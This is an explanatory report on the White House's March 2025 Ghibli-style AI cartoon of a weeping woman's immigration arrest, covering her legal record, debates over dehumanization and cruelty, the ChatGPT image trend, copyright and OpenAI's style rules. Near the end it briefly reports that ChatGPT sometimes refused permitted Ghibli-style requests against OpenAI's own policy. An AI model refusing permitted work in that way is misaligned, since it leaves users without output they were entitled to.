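# The White House's Studio Ghibli-style AI image of a weeping immigration detainee, March 2025

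## The woman, the arrest and the image

On 27 March 2025 the official White House account on X (formerly Twitter) posted a cartoon of an immigration officer handcuffing a weeping woman. The image was almost certainly AI-generated, and it imitated the soft, hand-drawn look of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. The woman was Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a 36-year-old citizen of the Dominican Republic with a federal drug conviction. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had deported her in 2020 and arrested her again in Philadelphia about two weeks before the cartoon appeared. Within a day the post had tens of millions of views. Critics called it heartless and a misuse of Ghibli's style, and White House aides defended it.

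The legal history comes mainly from an ICE press release dated the day after the Philadelphia arrest (ICE, 2025). Latin Times (2025) and NDTV (2025) reproduced the two White House posts with their dates.

- 6 June 2019: The Drug Enforcement Administration arrests Basora-Gonzalez and charges her in the federal district court for eastern Pennsylvania.
- 12 March 2020: After her guilty plea, the court sentences her to 12 months and one day in prison and four years of supervised release, a period of monitoring that follows a prison term.
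- 6 October 2020: ICE removes her to the Dominican Republic.
- 12 March 2025: ICE, the US Marshals Service and the federal firearms bureau arrest her in Philadelphia.
- 18 March 2025: The White House posts two photographs of the arrest on X.
- 25 March 2025: The AI company OpenAI adds a new image tool, GPT-4o image generation, to its chatbot ChatGPT.
- 27 March 2025: The White House posts the cartoon.

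Published accounts often get these dates wrong. *The White House's Studio Ghibli AI Deportation Tweet* (2025), an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, dates the arrest to 13 March, probably because ICE's release carries that date. Some outlets date the cartoon to 28 March, but the White House posted it on the afternoon of 27 March in Washington, when it was already the 28th in Japan. Latin Times dates the prison sentence to 2019, but that was the year of the drug arrest. Robertson's *ChatGPT’s Ghibli filter is political now, but it always was*, a column for the technology site The Verge, places the two posts on a single afternoon, although they were nine days apart.

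### The conviction and the reentry charge

In the 18 March post, the White House called Basora-Gonzalez "a previously deported alien felon convicted of fentanyl trafficking". She had pleaded guilty to attempted possession with intent to distribute 40 grams or more of fentanyl, and to aiding and abetting, which makes a person who helps with a federal crime as liable as the person who carries it out. A conviction for attempt does not require that the defendant ever received the drug, and intent to distribute does not require a sale.

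"Trafficking" is still a defensible word for her offense. ICE used it in the headline of a release that gives the exact charge, and the federal criminal code counts any felony under the Controlled Substances Act as a "drug trafficking crime". But the word suggests more than the plea establishes, and ICE's account of the case describes no sale. NDTV nonetheless called her a "convicted fentanyl dealer", and The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls* reported that a White House aide had accused her of "selling fentanyl".

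Reports also differ on how much of the prison term she served. The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Posts Its Most Unhinged Meme Yet* (2025) says the government deported her before she could finish it. Philly Mag's *Philadelphia Woman’s Arrest Makes White House Lawn* says she was deported before she had a chance to serve it at all. She was removed just under seven months after she was sentenced, so she could not have spent a full year in prison after that date. But any time in custody before sentencing would normally count toward the term, and ICE gave no figure for that.

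The photographs and the cartoon depict an arrest, though many accounts describe the cartoon as a picture of a deportation or a deportee. Basora-Gonzalez had been deported in October 2020 and had returned at some unknown date after that. When the cartoon appeared, she was in federal custody in the United States, waiting for a criminal case to proceed.

ICE had started administrative and criminal proceedings against her on the day of that arrest. It served notice that it intended to reinstate the old removal order, which allows the agency to deport a returning person without a new hearing before an immigration judge. It also obtained an arrest warrant and a criminal complaint from a federal magistrate judge and handed her to the US Marshals Service, pending a charge of illegal reentry, the federal crime of returning to the United States without permission after being deported. The Daily Beast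 reported that her court-appointed lawyer argued that the reentry did not make her a flight risk and that she should not be detained before trial, and that the government replied that detention was necessary.

A second deportation was therefore likely, but it had not happened. Know Your Meme nonetheless wrote of "the deportation of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez", and *Meme politics* (2025), an AFP report in The Guardian Nigeria, described the scene as an arrest "before her deportation". She was already living in Philadelphia when agents arrested her outside a restaurant where she reportedly worked, so NDTV was wrong to write that ICE had arrested her for "allegedly attempting to reenter".

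Searches of Philadelphia news and local federal prosecutors' announcements found no outcome for the reentry case. Philly Mag published the latest report of her status in late April 2025, when the White House had put her arrest photograph on a yard sign on its lawn. At that point she faced a charge of illegal reentry. The crime carries a maximum of two years in prison, or ten if the earlier deportation followed a felony conviction and twenty if it followed an "aggravated felony", a category that includes drug trafficking offenses. Actual sentences are often far shorter. In June 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, announced eight reentry sentences, first in *Five Foreign Nationals Sentenced for Illegally Reentering the United States After Deportation* and then in *Three Foreign Nationals Sentenced for Illegally Reentering the United States After Deportation*.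 All eight were between just under three months and just over four months, with removal to follow.

Basora-Gonzalez is not among those eight defendants. The announcements don't mention an earlier drug trafficking conviction for any of them, so their sentences are a poor guide to hers. If her case followed the same general course, ICE has probably deported her again by now, but this is a guess based on their cases.

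### The photographs and the cartoon

The woman's tears were central to the message before the cartoon was made. The 18 March post ended with the line "She wept when taken into custody (picture attached)". The White House also posted the arrest photographs on Instagram with nearly the same caption, according to ULM Hawkeye, the student newspaper of the University of Louisiana Monroe. In April, Philly Mag printed two calmer photographs of the same arrest and complained that the White House had chosen "the most gruesome and emotional" picture for the yard sign.

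The White House posted the cartoon with a link but no caption. Latin Times described the post as a reply to the 18 March post, while Know Your Meme called it a quote post, which X displays with the earlier post underneath. The version NDTV reproduced contains a bare link, which fits Know Your Meme's description. If it was a quote post, users who saw the cartoon on X would have had the original accusation and photographs just below it, while people who saw a screenshot or cropped copy may have had neither.

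In the cartoon, a stout officer stands in front of an American flag and handcuffs a woman whose face is crumpled with distress. Know Your Meme describes the officer as a white man and the woman as wearing a netted hair cap, a black shirt and gray pants, clothes that would suit a restaurant kitchen. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* calls the officer "stern-looking", and Robertson's column calls him "stone-faced".

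The tears and the handcuffs come from the photographs, but the national flag and the officer's pose and hard expression are new. These small changes turn a record of a woman crying during an arrest into a scene between two characters, with the flag behind one of them. The cartoon is clearly a drawing, unlike the realistic altered image of a later arrest that was part of the debate Fortune (2026) covered.

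### The image tool and the Ghibli trend

GPT-4o image generation lets a user upload a photograph to ChatGPT and type an instruction, such as to redraw it in the style of Studio Ghibli. In outline, the software converts the photograph and the words into numerical codes, then generates the new picture piece by piece, basing each piece on the photograph, the instruction and the pieces already in place. Engineers call this method autoregressive. OpenAI's earlier image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, used diffusion, which starts from random visual noise and removes it over many steps to form a picture.

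GPT-4o image generation produces a new picture using a photograph as a guide, so the popular name "Ghibli filter" is a little misleading. A filter recolors or distorts the pixels of an existing photograph. With GPT-4o, the arrangement of the figures, their clothes and their gestures tend to survive, while faces and backgrounds can change and objects can appear that weren't in the photograph. If the White House used this tool, the flag and the officer's expression could have come from a typed instruction, or the software could have added them unprompted. Nobody outside the White House has seen the instruction, but in either case somebody there looked at the result and chose to publish it.

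The wave of Ghibli-style pictures began on the day of the release, two days before the White House posted its cartoon. Know Your Meme traces it to a post by an X user, Grant Slatton. Others were soon converting family photographs and well-known memes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait and joked that the company's processors were "melting" under the load. The tool was at first open only to paying subscribers, and OpenAI delayed the free version because of high demand. OpenAI later counted more than 130 million users and more than 700 million images in the first week. NDTV noted that big brands, influencers and politicians had already joined in by the time the White House did.

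That timing is the main reason to think the cartoon came from ChatGPT, since the style had spread across X over the previous two days. ChatGPT is by far the likeliest tool, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the post named no tool. Robertson judged the picture "almost certainly AI-generated" and its style unmistakably that of the ChatGPT imitations, but allowed that another generator could have produced it. He half-jokingly put the chance that the White House had commissioned a human artist at 1 percent. Axios described the cartoon as "in the vein of" ChatGPT's Ghibli portraits. The Daily Beast, in its article on the White House aides, stated as fact that the creators used ChatGPT. It cited no source, and the White House had declined to comment to the outlet on its use of memes. One of the aides called the picture "a drawing".

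Know Your Meme, in an entry last updated on 28 March 2025, recorded over 51 million views, 133,000 likes and 12,000 replies for the post within a day. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, and one person can account for several, so the figure does not show how many people saw the post or approved of it. The post drew about one like for every 380 views. A hostile quote post by jaubreyYT, who asked what anyone could "even say about this", drew more likes than the cartoon itself in the same period, with over 225,000.

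## Was the image dehumanizing? The critics' case and the White House's reply

Most of the cartoon's named critics used words other than "dehumanizing". Robertson called the post "performative sadism". GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* quotes Charlie Warzel, who wrote in The Atlantic that it had the "ironic detachment and glee" of the internet's worst trolls. Mark Hass, who teaches strategic communication at Arizona State University, told the news agency AFP that such posts trivialize immigration and demean people, The Guardian Nigeria reported. In the same report, Marcus Maloney, a sociologist at Coventry University, came closest to the charge by warning that this kind of callousness can open the door to policies that dehumanize minorities. The Daily Beast reported that Democrats called the picture offensive and disrespectful, but it named none of them.

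Sadism, trivialization and dehumanization are different charges, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

### What dehumanization means

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam defines dehumanization as the denial of full humanness to others and distinguishes two kinds of humanness that people can deny.

What Haslam calls the animalistic form of dehumanization denies people uniquely human traits, the ones thought to separate them from animals, such as self-control, refinement, moral sense and higher thought. People denied these traits seem coarse, childish or beast-like, and others usually feel disgust and contempt for them. Comparing an ethnic group to rats or parasites is a standard example.

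Human nature, in Haslam's sense, covers traits that seem central to being a person whether or not other animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individual will. In the mechanistic form of dehumanization, people see someone as lacking these traits, like an object or a machine that is interchangeable with others of the same type, and they usually respond with indifference. A person can be subjected to both forms at once, and neither requires violence or hatred.

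In ordinary usage, humiliation means lowering people in front of others, cruelty means causing suffering or enjoying it, and trivialization means treating a serious matter as a slight one. Haslam notes that humiliation often accompanies the animalistic form of dehumanization, but a person can do any of the three without denying that the target is fully human.

Haslam's article is 19 years older than the cartoon, so applying its model here is an inference, not Haslam's own finding. The animalistic form fits poorly. The woman has no animal features, and nothing in the drawing suggests dirt or stupidity. Her open weeping might suggest a lack of self-control, and Haslam counts childlike portrayals as animalistic, but most viewers would see an adult in distress. The mechanistic form also looks like a bad fit at first, because she shows the only strong emotion in the scene and the stone-faced officer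 is more machine-like by Haslam's criteria.

A better argument for the mechanistic reading comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of objectification, which Haslam draws on. It includes using a person as a tool and assuming that their feelings can be neglected. The White House used a woman's arrest as material for a joke, in a style that people were applying to everything that week, and treated her visible misery as the punchline.

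The philosopher Kate Manne objects to this whole line of thought. Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, argues that people often commit cruelties knowing that their victims are human, and that many cruelties depend on that knowledge. Calling someone a rat is humiliating only if the target can understand the insult and has a human standing to lose. Manne quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes that the persecutors in a genocide acknowledge their victims' humanity "in the very act of humiliating" and torturing them. Manne argues that the aggressor usually sees the victim in some hostile social role, such as an enemy or an insubordinate, and wants to put that person back in their place. Manne (2026), in *Ordinary Cruelty*, makes a similar case about misogyny, tracing it to moral vilification, entitlement and devaluation more than to dehumanization.

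The White House's posts fit Manne's account well. The 18 March post identified Basora-Gonzalez as a felon and then reported that she wept. The joke depends on her having understood what was happening to her and minded it. It casts her as a wrongdoer getting what she deserves, which people at the White House could find funny without thinking of her as less than human.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, a persistent critic of Manne's view, argues in *Real Dehumanization* (2025) that dehumanizers see their victims as wholly human and wholly subhuman at the same time. If so, signs that the White House recognized the woman's humanity do not clear it of the charge. But Smith's test is hard to meet. It requires seeing the other person as a lesser kind of creature, and Smith expects that attitude to make the victim seem uncanny or monstrous, while the weeping woman in the cartoon is neither.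 Smith also separates dehumanization from xenophobia, which would be a simpler explanation of the post.

*A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (Killmister 2023) offers critics a better basis for calling the image dehumanizing, because it defines dehumanization by how people treat others instead of by what they think of them. Under that definition, critics would not have to guess what White House aides believed. They would have to argue that turning a prisoner's distress into a joke is the kind of treatment that counts, which the cartoon's critics did not do.

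By the psychological definitions, then, the charge of dehumanization is doubtful, and the charge of humiliation is much easier to support. This is a weak defense of the image because, if Manne is right, people can treat others very badly while seeing them as entirely human.

### The critics' argument

No single critic set out a complete argument against the post, but their remarks combine into one:

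1. The woman in the cartoon is a real person, whom the government had named and was holding in custody.
2. The cartoon invites an audience to enjoy her distress.
3. The publisher was that same government.
4. The post therefore degraded both the woman and the office that published it.

Robertson's column describes the post as a "jokey national public humiliation" of a detainee who seemed fairly low-level, and as a way to "bully the powerless". Because Basora-Gonzalez was in custody, she had almost no way to reply.

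The White House added no caption to the cartoon, so whether it invites enjoyment is a matter of interpretation. Warzel's evidence is that the White House had put an arrest into a lighthearted trend. The most direct evidence came from Billy McLaughlin, the White House's director of digital content, who reposted the cartoon on a personal Instagram account with the caption "Fenty girl bye". The Daily Beast took "Fenty" to be short for fentanyl, and it is also the name of the singer Rihanna's lingerie range. The caption is difficult to read as anything but a joke at the woman's expense.

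The account's earlier posts support the same reading. In February it published a Valentine's card with the floating heads of Trump and the border czar, Tom Homan, and a rhyme threatening deportation. It also posted a video titled "ASMR: Illegal Alien Deportation Flight", which presented the sound of shackles as soothing, like the whispers and taps in other ASMR videos. In March it responded to news of the deportation of Rasha Alawieh, a Lebanese kidney specialist at Brown University, with a photograph of Trump waving from a McDonald's drive-thru window, as Axios reported.

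The third premise separates the cartoon from ordinary online nastiness, because a private troll who mocks a prisoner has no power to arrest anyone. Roland Meyer, a professor of digital cultures in Zurich, said in NPR's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* that the administration's posts demonstrate state power and help make its aggressive treatment of immigrants seem normal. Hass told AFP that flippant language from the White House hurts "the gravitas of the presidency" at home and abroad.

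### The White House's replies

According to The Daily Beast, the people who answered the critics were also among those behind the memes, a handful of young aides in and around the Office of Communications. It named McLaughlin, who took the digital job at 29 and had worked for the National Rifle Association, and two more senior officials. Alex Pfeiffer, 28, the principal deputy communications director, had been a producer on Tucker Carlson's Fox News program. Kaelan Dorr, 32, a deputy communications director, had run marketing for GETTR, a social media platform for conservatives. The Daily Beast did not establish which of them, if any, made or approved the cartoon.

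Pfeiffer replied that the cartoon was "a drawing depicting a convicted fentanyl dealer being arrested by ICE", and that some people were "more upset about a drawing than the poisoning of Americans". Pfeiffer added that the administration would keep arresting and deporting fentanyl dealers, "even the ones that cry". Dorr was disappointed that people were more upset about a meme than about the fentanyl crisis, and said they hated the president so much that they were defending someone who had "contributed to the murder of Americans by selling fentanyl". Dorr's statement ended, "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue." NPR later called this a White House tagline, and Common Dreams reported that Dorr used it again in 2026 about another altered arrest picture.

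Both aides answered the premise about the woman by pointing to her conviction. At its best, their argument is that the public has a strong interest in arrests like this one. Fentanyl and similar drugs were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, she had admitted a serious fentanyl offense, and she had returned after the government removed her. Comic Sands' *White House Slammed After Turning Sobbing Woman's ICE Arrest Into AI-Generated Cartoon* quotes an ICE press release in which Brian McShane, acting head of the agency's Philadelphia removal office, made this case soberly. He said the arrest showed a commitment to protecting communities from criminals who threaten public safety.

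Dorr's version goes well beyond the record. Basora-Gonzalez's guilty plea did not even establish a sale. ICE's account of the case mentions no death, and a year and a day would be a very surprising sentence for someone a court held responsible for a killing. Dorr may have meant only that the fentanyl trade kills people and that anyone who joins it shares the blame. That is a reasonable moral view about the trade, but Dorr stated it as a fact about Basora-Gonzalez.

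The critics objected to the use of her tears as entertainment, which a firm immigration policy does not need. Pfeiffer's remark about dealers who cry comes closest to answering this objection. Tears do not make an arrest unjust, and a government could not enforce the law if it stopped whenever a suspect wept, but the critics had not asked it to stop. McLaughlin's caption also makes it harder to claim that the post was only a stern message about enforcement.

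The complaint that people cared more about a meme than about fentanyl fails as a defense of the cartoon, because a person can think fentanyl far worse than any meme and still think the meme wrong. It has some force as a remark about social media, where a cartoon can draw more attention in a day than a year of overdose deaths does. Objecting to the post also did not mean defending the detainee's crime. Robertson condemned the post "even if we assume all its information is accurate".

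Dorr's tagline is closer to a refusal to answer the objection that the government itself published the image. A defender could argue that Trump had campaigned on deportations and won, and that an administration may publicize what it was elected to do in whatever style its supporters enjoy. Maloney, though a critic, told AFP that offensiveness can come across as authentic and as a sign of outsider status. On this view, the old gravitas was part of what Trump's voters had rejected. This argument answers Hass's complaint about the office, at least for people who share that taste, but it doesn't address the treatment of the woman.

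### Harder cases

Changing one feature of the episode at a time shows which reasons each side really depends on.

The 18 March photographs had already shown a real woman in custody to a mass audience, with a caption that drew attention to her tears. They also show her actual face, so they are arguably a worse invasion of her privacy than the cartoon. Yet The Daily Beast reported that the cartoon caused an "explosion of scrutiny". The critics' objection must therefore rest heavily on the mockery, or they should have been about as angry nine days earlier. The comparison is awkward for the White House too, because its defenders can call the photographs, which came with her name, her conviction and the reason for her arrest, public information, but the cartoon added nothing to what the public already knew.

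Robertson allows that without the White House's name on the drawing, "you could even read it as a protest of these arrests". This is a serious problem for anyone who says that the drawing itself is dehumanizing, since a protester could have posted it as an appeal for pity. It helps Pfeiffer less than it might seem to, because the critics objected mostly to what the White House did with the drawing. Basora-Gonzalez is a real person, and a protester would also bear some blame for using her worst moment without asking her.

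Nearly everything Dorr and Pfeiffer said in the cartoon's defense depended on the detainee's conviction. Yet earlier that month, the White House used its account to mock Alawieh, who had a valid visa and a court order temporarily blocking her removal, according to The Daily Beast. The White House justified her expulsion by saying she had attended the funeral of an apparent Hezbollah member, but neither The Daily Beast nor Axios mentioned any criminal conviction. The detainee's conviction gave the aides a good reply to the cartoon's critics, but the White House evidently didn't require a conviction before mocking someone.

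The critics' argument has a similar problem. Robertson calls the woman a "fairly low-level" detainee, which implies that mocking a drug lord or a murderer would be less bad. Many readers would agree, but the seriousness of the crime is irrelevant if the principle is that a government should not mock the people it is holding. This stricter principle is easier to defend because officials sometimes arrest people by mistake. Robertson mentions that agents might mistake an autism awareness tattoo for a gang symbol. Basora-Gonzalez's drug conviction was not in doubt, but she had not yet been tried for illegal reentry, the charge on which she was now being held.

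In the last case, which is real, a yard sign with her arrest photograph stood on the White House lawn in late April 2025, among signs showing other people the government had arrested. The White House's post on X, which Philly Mag reproduced, warned immigrants that they would face justice and deportation, and that "your mugshot may just end up on a yard sign at the White House". The signs had no Ghibli style and no crying cartoon figure, but every step of the critics' argument still applies to them, so the objection cannot be mainly about AI. The post's wording is also relevant to the aides' defense, because it presents public display as a consequence of arrest, alongside deportation, though no court had imposed it. The post announces humiliation as a policy, which makes it better evidence for the critics than the cartoon.

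Haslam's concept of mechanistic dehumanization also fits the signs better than the cartoon, because one woman's face in a row of similar signs is closer to an interchangeable specimen than the cartoon's single, expressive figure is.

### Sympathy and backlash

Some critics worried that the image would hurt the administration's cause. Robertson reports that a prominent Silicon Valley conservative, unnamed in the column, pointed out that most people who see a sobbing anime woman and a stone-faced agent will not sympathize with the agent. This objection is tactical, but it also weakens the charge of dehumanization. If ordinary viewers pity the woman, they can still easily see her humanity in the drawing, whatever the White House intended.

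The journalist Zaid Jilani criticized the post on political grounds in UnHerd (2025) two days later. Jilani thought the White House's social media staff had spent too long among very online partisans and no longer knew how strange their jokes looked to other Americans. Jilani believed that most voters wanted tighter immigration controls, but that harsh rhetoric and the separation of children from their parents had turned the public against Trump's approach in his first term. Jilani thought the same could happen again, and that moderates and independents might punish the president at the midterm elections.

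Jacob Neiheisel, a political scientist at the University at Buffalo, told Axios that turning deportations into memes "looks cruel" but was unlikely to cause a political backlash. He said the people in the middle whom it might put off were "fairly checked out" and would probably not notice. The people who took offense would never have joined Trump's coalition, he said, and those who got the joke really liked it.

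Jilani and Neiheisel disagree mainly about whether people in the political middle were paying attention. The post's view count doesn't show whether they were. Neiheisel gave an expert judgment, not a measurement, and the first-term precedent Jilani cites involved a policy of taking children from their parents, which was much more significant than a cartoon.

Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, doubted that outrage hurts the administration. He told NPR in August 2025 that making people "freak out and cry foul" was probably part of the point of its posts, because arguments, shares and news coverage all bring attention. This too is an expert's interpretation of motive, and Milner offered no data on how the posts performed. The banner on staff member Dorr's X profile gives his view some support. It imitated a shocked critic asking whether the White House had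 really posted this, in the alternating capitals that people use online for mockery. If Milner is right, the hostile quote post that drew more likes than the cartoon did not hurt the White House, since everyone who shared it also shared the cartoon.

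## Whether the Studio Ghibli style was wrongly taken: fans, artists and OpenAI's rules

People who objected to the cartoon on Studio Ghibli's behalf often mixed three complaints: that ChatGPT copies the studio's style without its consent, that OpenAI trained it on the studio's films without a license, and that the White House used the style for a message the style's creators would reject.

The complaints about consent and training apply to every picture in the Ghibli trend. The White House cartoon adds only a complaint about the message, and even that was not entirely new. Perrigo reported in *How Those Studio Ghibli Memes Are a Sign of OpenAI's Trump-Era Shift* that users also made Ghibli-style pictures of Adolf Hitler and of the murder of George Floyd that week. The White House cartoon differed from those pictures because a government was using the style to advertise its own arrests.

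### Reactions to the cartoon

The artist Karla Ortiz grew up watching the films of Hayao Miyazaki, Studio Ghibli's co-founder and best-known director, and is suing AI image companies other than OpenAI for copyright infringement. After the White House posted the cartoon, Ortiz wrote of seeing Miyazaki's work "butchered to generate something so foul" and hoped the studio would sue "the hell out of" OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ortiz was angry about the image's message, but a copyright lawsuit would have to be about copying or training, and the court would have little reason to consider the message.

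Book and Film Globe's *The Week Everything Went To Hell, Studio Ghibli-Style* quotes the YouTuber Houston Coley, who shared the White House's post and commented that it was using the style of a famously anti-fascist artist "to sanction literal fascist propaganda". According to Republic World's *'Beyond Shameful'*, other fans replied that Miyazaki would have disapproved. The article adds that he skipped the 2003 Academy Awards, where *Spirited Away* won an Oscar, to protest the invasion of Iraq.

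Fans also quoted *Porco Rosso*, Miyazaki's 1992 film about an Italian fighter pilot who has turned into a pig. When an old comrade urges him to join the fascist air force, the pilot answers that he would rather be a pig than a fascist. The version that Book and Film Globe printed, "Better a pig, than a Gen A.I. user", mocked people who used the tool rather than the White House. Almost nine months after the White House's post, Dylan Fugel connected the film with the post in Design Observer's *I'd rather be a pig* (2025). He called the borrowing "especially heinous" because the studio's films are so firmly against militarism.

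Given his politics, Miyazaki would probably dislike the cartoon, but this isn't certain, since someone can hate war and still want the police to arrest fentanyl traffickers. The art historian Sigourney Schultz focused more on how the films treat their characters than on his politics. In *Dispirited Away* (Design Observer, 2025), Schultz compared the sobbing detainee with Chihiro, the heroine of *Spirited Away*, who weeps into a rice ball that a friend has given her. The audience is meant to feel for Chihiro. Schultz argued that the White House took the warmth of such scenes and used it to "aestheticize harm".

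This is the best version of the complaint about the message, but the comparison also weakens it. Viewers who remember Chihiro might well pity the woman, as the Silicon Valley conservative in Robertson's column expected. The style could make an arrest look gentle or the person arrested look innocent, and nobody has tested which effect was stronger.

### What Miyazaki called "an insult to life itself"

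Critics of the cartoon and of the wider trend often quoted Miyazaki's phrase "an insult to life itself". Miyazaki said it in 2016, about eight years before ChatGPT could make such pictures, while looking at something quite unlike a Ghibli film, though Schultz wrote that he had said it of AI-generated art.

The Philadelphia Inquirer described the documentary footage, in which Miyazaki watched a demonstration of computer-generated movement showing a writhing body dragging itself along by its head. The presenter said AI could produce grotesque movements that humans can't imagine, and that these might suit zombies. Miyazaki replied that he thought of a friend with a disability, whose arm is so stiff that even a high five is hard for him, and could not find the animation interesting. "Whoever creates this stuff has no idea what pain is," he said. He added that he would never wish to use the technology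 in his own work.

In a newsletter on the trend, the technology writer Max Read doubted that Miyazaki was condemning all AI animation rather than just that demonstration, though Read still called the phrase a rallying cry (Read, 2025). Miyazaki's refusal to use "this technology" suggests a wider dislike, but his specific reason was that the makers had turned a body in distress into a spectacle without thinking about people who live with pain. That objection applies rather well to a cartoon that makes a joke of a weeping prisoner and hardly to a family portrait in soft colors, although only Miyazaki could say whether he would agree.

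### What the studio has said since

Neither Miyazaki nor Studio Ghibli appears to have commented on the cartoon. The studio declined to comment on the trend on 28 March 2025, according to a later version of the Associated Press report published by Star 99.7, *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns*. An X user who wanted to rally support for the AI pictures apparently faked a cease-and-desist letter that circulated under the studio's name. Miyazaki had still not spoken directly about the new images in mid-April, according to *Studio Ghibli vs AI* (2025) by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

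The studio's leaders finally discussed the trend in the summer of 2026 and were calmer about it than their fans. "We didn't think much of it, to be honest," the director Goro Miyazaki, Hayao's son, told Bloomberg, as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*. He said it would be a problem if someone started making a lot of money out of it.

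In September the studio's chairman, Toshio Suzuki, told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that he had turned down interviews in 2025 because he expected people to get bored. *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend* (Zotomayor, 2026) summarizes the interview in English. Suzuki found AI animation uninteresting and said that Miyazaki does not even know what generative AI is. Baseel (2026), in *Ghibli’s Toshio Suzuki not impressed by generative AI images*, suspected that the remark about Miyazaki was a joke about how little the director cares. Joke or not, the remark is hard to reconcile with Robertson's description of Miyazaki as one of the most famously anti-AI artists in the world.

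These interviews weaken the complaint about consent, since fans were angrier on the studio's behalf than its leaders were, but they do not settle it. Not minding something afterward is different from having agreed to it. Goro Miyazaki's condition about money may also have been met already, since Robertson wrote that Altman was promoting the Ghibli-style pictures as a feature of ChatGPT's paid plans, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the style earned.

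The studio's side has been firmer about training. In October 2025 the Content Overseas Distribution Association, a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. The group was writing about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

### Reactions to the trend in general

Most of the artists quoted in news reports were talking about the trend, so their remarks don't show what they thought of the White House. Henry Thurlow, an American animator who has worked on *One Piece* and *Attack on Titan*, called the pictures "akin to trolling" in Otaku USA Magazine's *Animators From One Piece and More Respond to OpenAI’s Studio Ghibli AI*. He compared becoming a good artist to becoming an Olympic athlete, which he said nobody can "democratize", but he exempted people who were only having fun with friends from his criticism.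 Alex Hirsch, creator of the cartoon series *Gravity Falls*, sarcastically congratulated Altman on planning to send Ghibli a big royalty check.

The Washington Post's *AI generated Ghibli images go viral as OpenAI loosens its rules* (2025) reported criticism from Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist who helped create Glaze, a tool that protects artists' work from AI mimicry. Zhao said that Altman had tacitly approved the trend with his Ghibli-style profile picture, and that this was more insulting because OpenAI claimed to block imitations of living artists. Robertson, borrowing from the technology writer Brian Merchant, similarly argued that by using Ghibli's work for publicity, OpenAI was telling artists it would take what it wanted with or without their consent.

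The illustrator Reid Southen said, in an interview that Read quotes, that the most imitated styles end up feeling cheap through no fault of the originals. That harm doesn't depend on whether the imitation is legal or how the studio feels about it. Read had some sympathy with this, but found it hard to see such a short-lived fad as a pressing threat to Miyazaki's artistic integrity. Suzuki's remark that people soon got bored supports Read's point that the fad was short-lived.

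Many users were delighted. Janu Lingeswaran, an entrepreneur in Germany, turned a photograph of his cat Mali into a Ghibli-style picture and told the Associated Press that he was thinking of hanging it on the wall. *For a Brief Moment, Everything Was Ghibli* (Reidy, 2025) described the trend as a reprieve from social media posts meant to enrage people, but the White House's image cut that reprieve short.

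Benton, Choi and Luo, three communication researchers at Montclair State University in New Jersey, tried to measure the mood on social media in *An insult to life itself*. They used Brandwatch, a commercial program that automatically labels the sentiment of posts, and identified 129,000 posts about "Ghibli AI" between 21 March and 8 April 2025. They found 514.3% more negative posts than positive ones, a ratio of about 6.1 to one. The study's text gives the ratio as "seven to one", which would require 600% more.

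Yet the program detected joy more often than any other emotion. Benton and colleagues suggest that people may have been uneasy about the technology while enjoying the jokes. The labels could also be wrong, because software often misreads sarcasm. The study measured the trend as a whole and gives no separate figures for the White House's picture, which it reproduces as an example. The themes it lists are about art, ethics and OpenAI, not immigration.

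### The copyright question

Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so a human cartoonist could have drawn the arrest in Ghibli's style without permission. Josh Weigensberg, a partner at the law firm Pryor Cashman, accepted this principle but said in the Associated Press report that what people call style can include specific elements of a work. Someone could freeze a frame of *Spirited Away*, he said, and find identical or very similar elements in an AI picture.

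That would be hard to show for the cartoon, because its figures come from the arrest photographs and none of the published descriptions mentions a character or setting from a Ghibli film.

The complaint about training is more serious legally, because training involves copying whole works. OpenAI wrote that it trained the model on pictures in a "vast variety of image styles" (OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*), but it did not answer the Associated Press when asked whether it had a license for Ghibli's work. The Washington Post noted that datasets of Ghibli films and stills are easy to find online. The tool imitates the style so well that OpenAI very likely used some of these pictures, though fan art could have contributed too.

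AI companies argue that such training is fair use, a US legal doctrine that sometimes lets people reuse copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the effect on the market for the original. An expert quoted by GZERO Media said this effect could be much greater if a company optimizes and markets a model to imitate one author. Altman's enthusiasm for the trend could therefore matter in court, but the White House's post would add little to the case.

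The complaint about the image's message is the weakest legally. Many countries let authors object to degrading treatment of their work, but this right covers only particular works, and the White House did not alter a scene from a film. The complaint is a moral one, and Miyazaki, who could make it with more authority than anyone else, has not done so.

### OpenAI's rules in March 2025

OpenAI published its rules in a safety document, *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), on the day it released the tool. It said it had set the tool to refuse when a user asks for a picture in the style of a living artist. A spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, then told The Washington Post that the company did permit "broader studio styles", which users had used to make "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations".

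Miyazaki was alive, aged 84, when the tool came out, so under these rules ChatGPT should have refused requests that named him but accepted those that named his studio. A studio's style belongs to many people, which is some reason to treat it differently, but the look that users wanted was largely Miyazaki's own, so the distinction gave him little protection. Even so, The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, apparently against OpenAI's intentions.

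OpenAI also began to allow pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to block in its earlier DALL·E generators. Public figures could opt out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, wrote that week that the company was moving away from blanket refusals toward a narrower effort to prevent "real-world harm" (*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, 2025).

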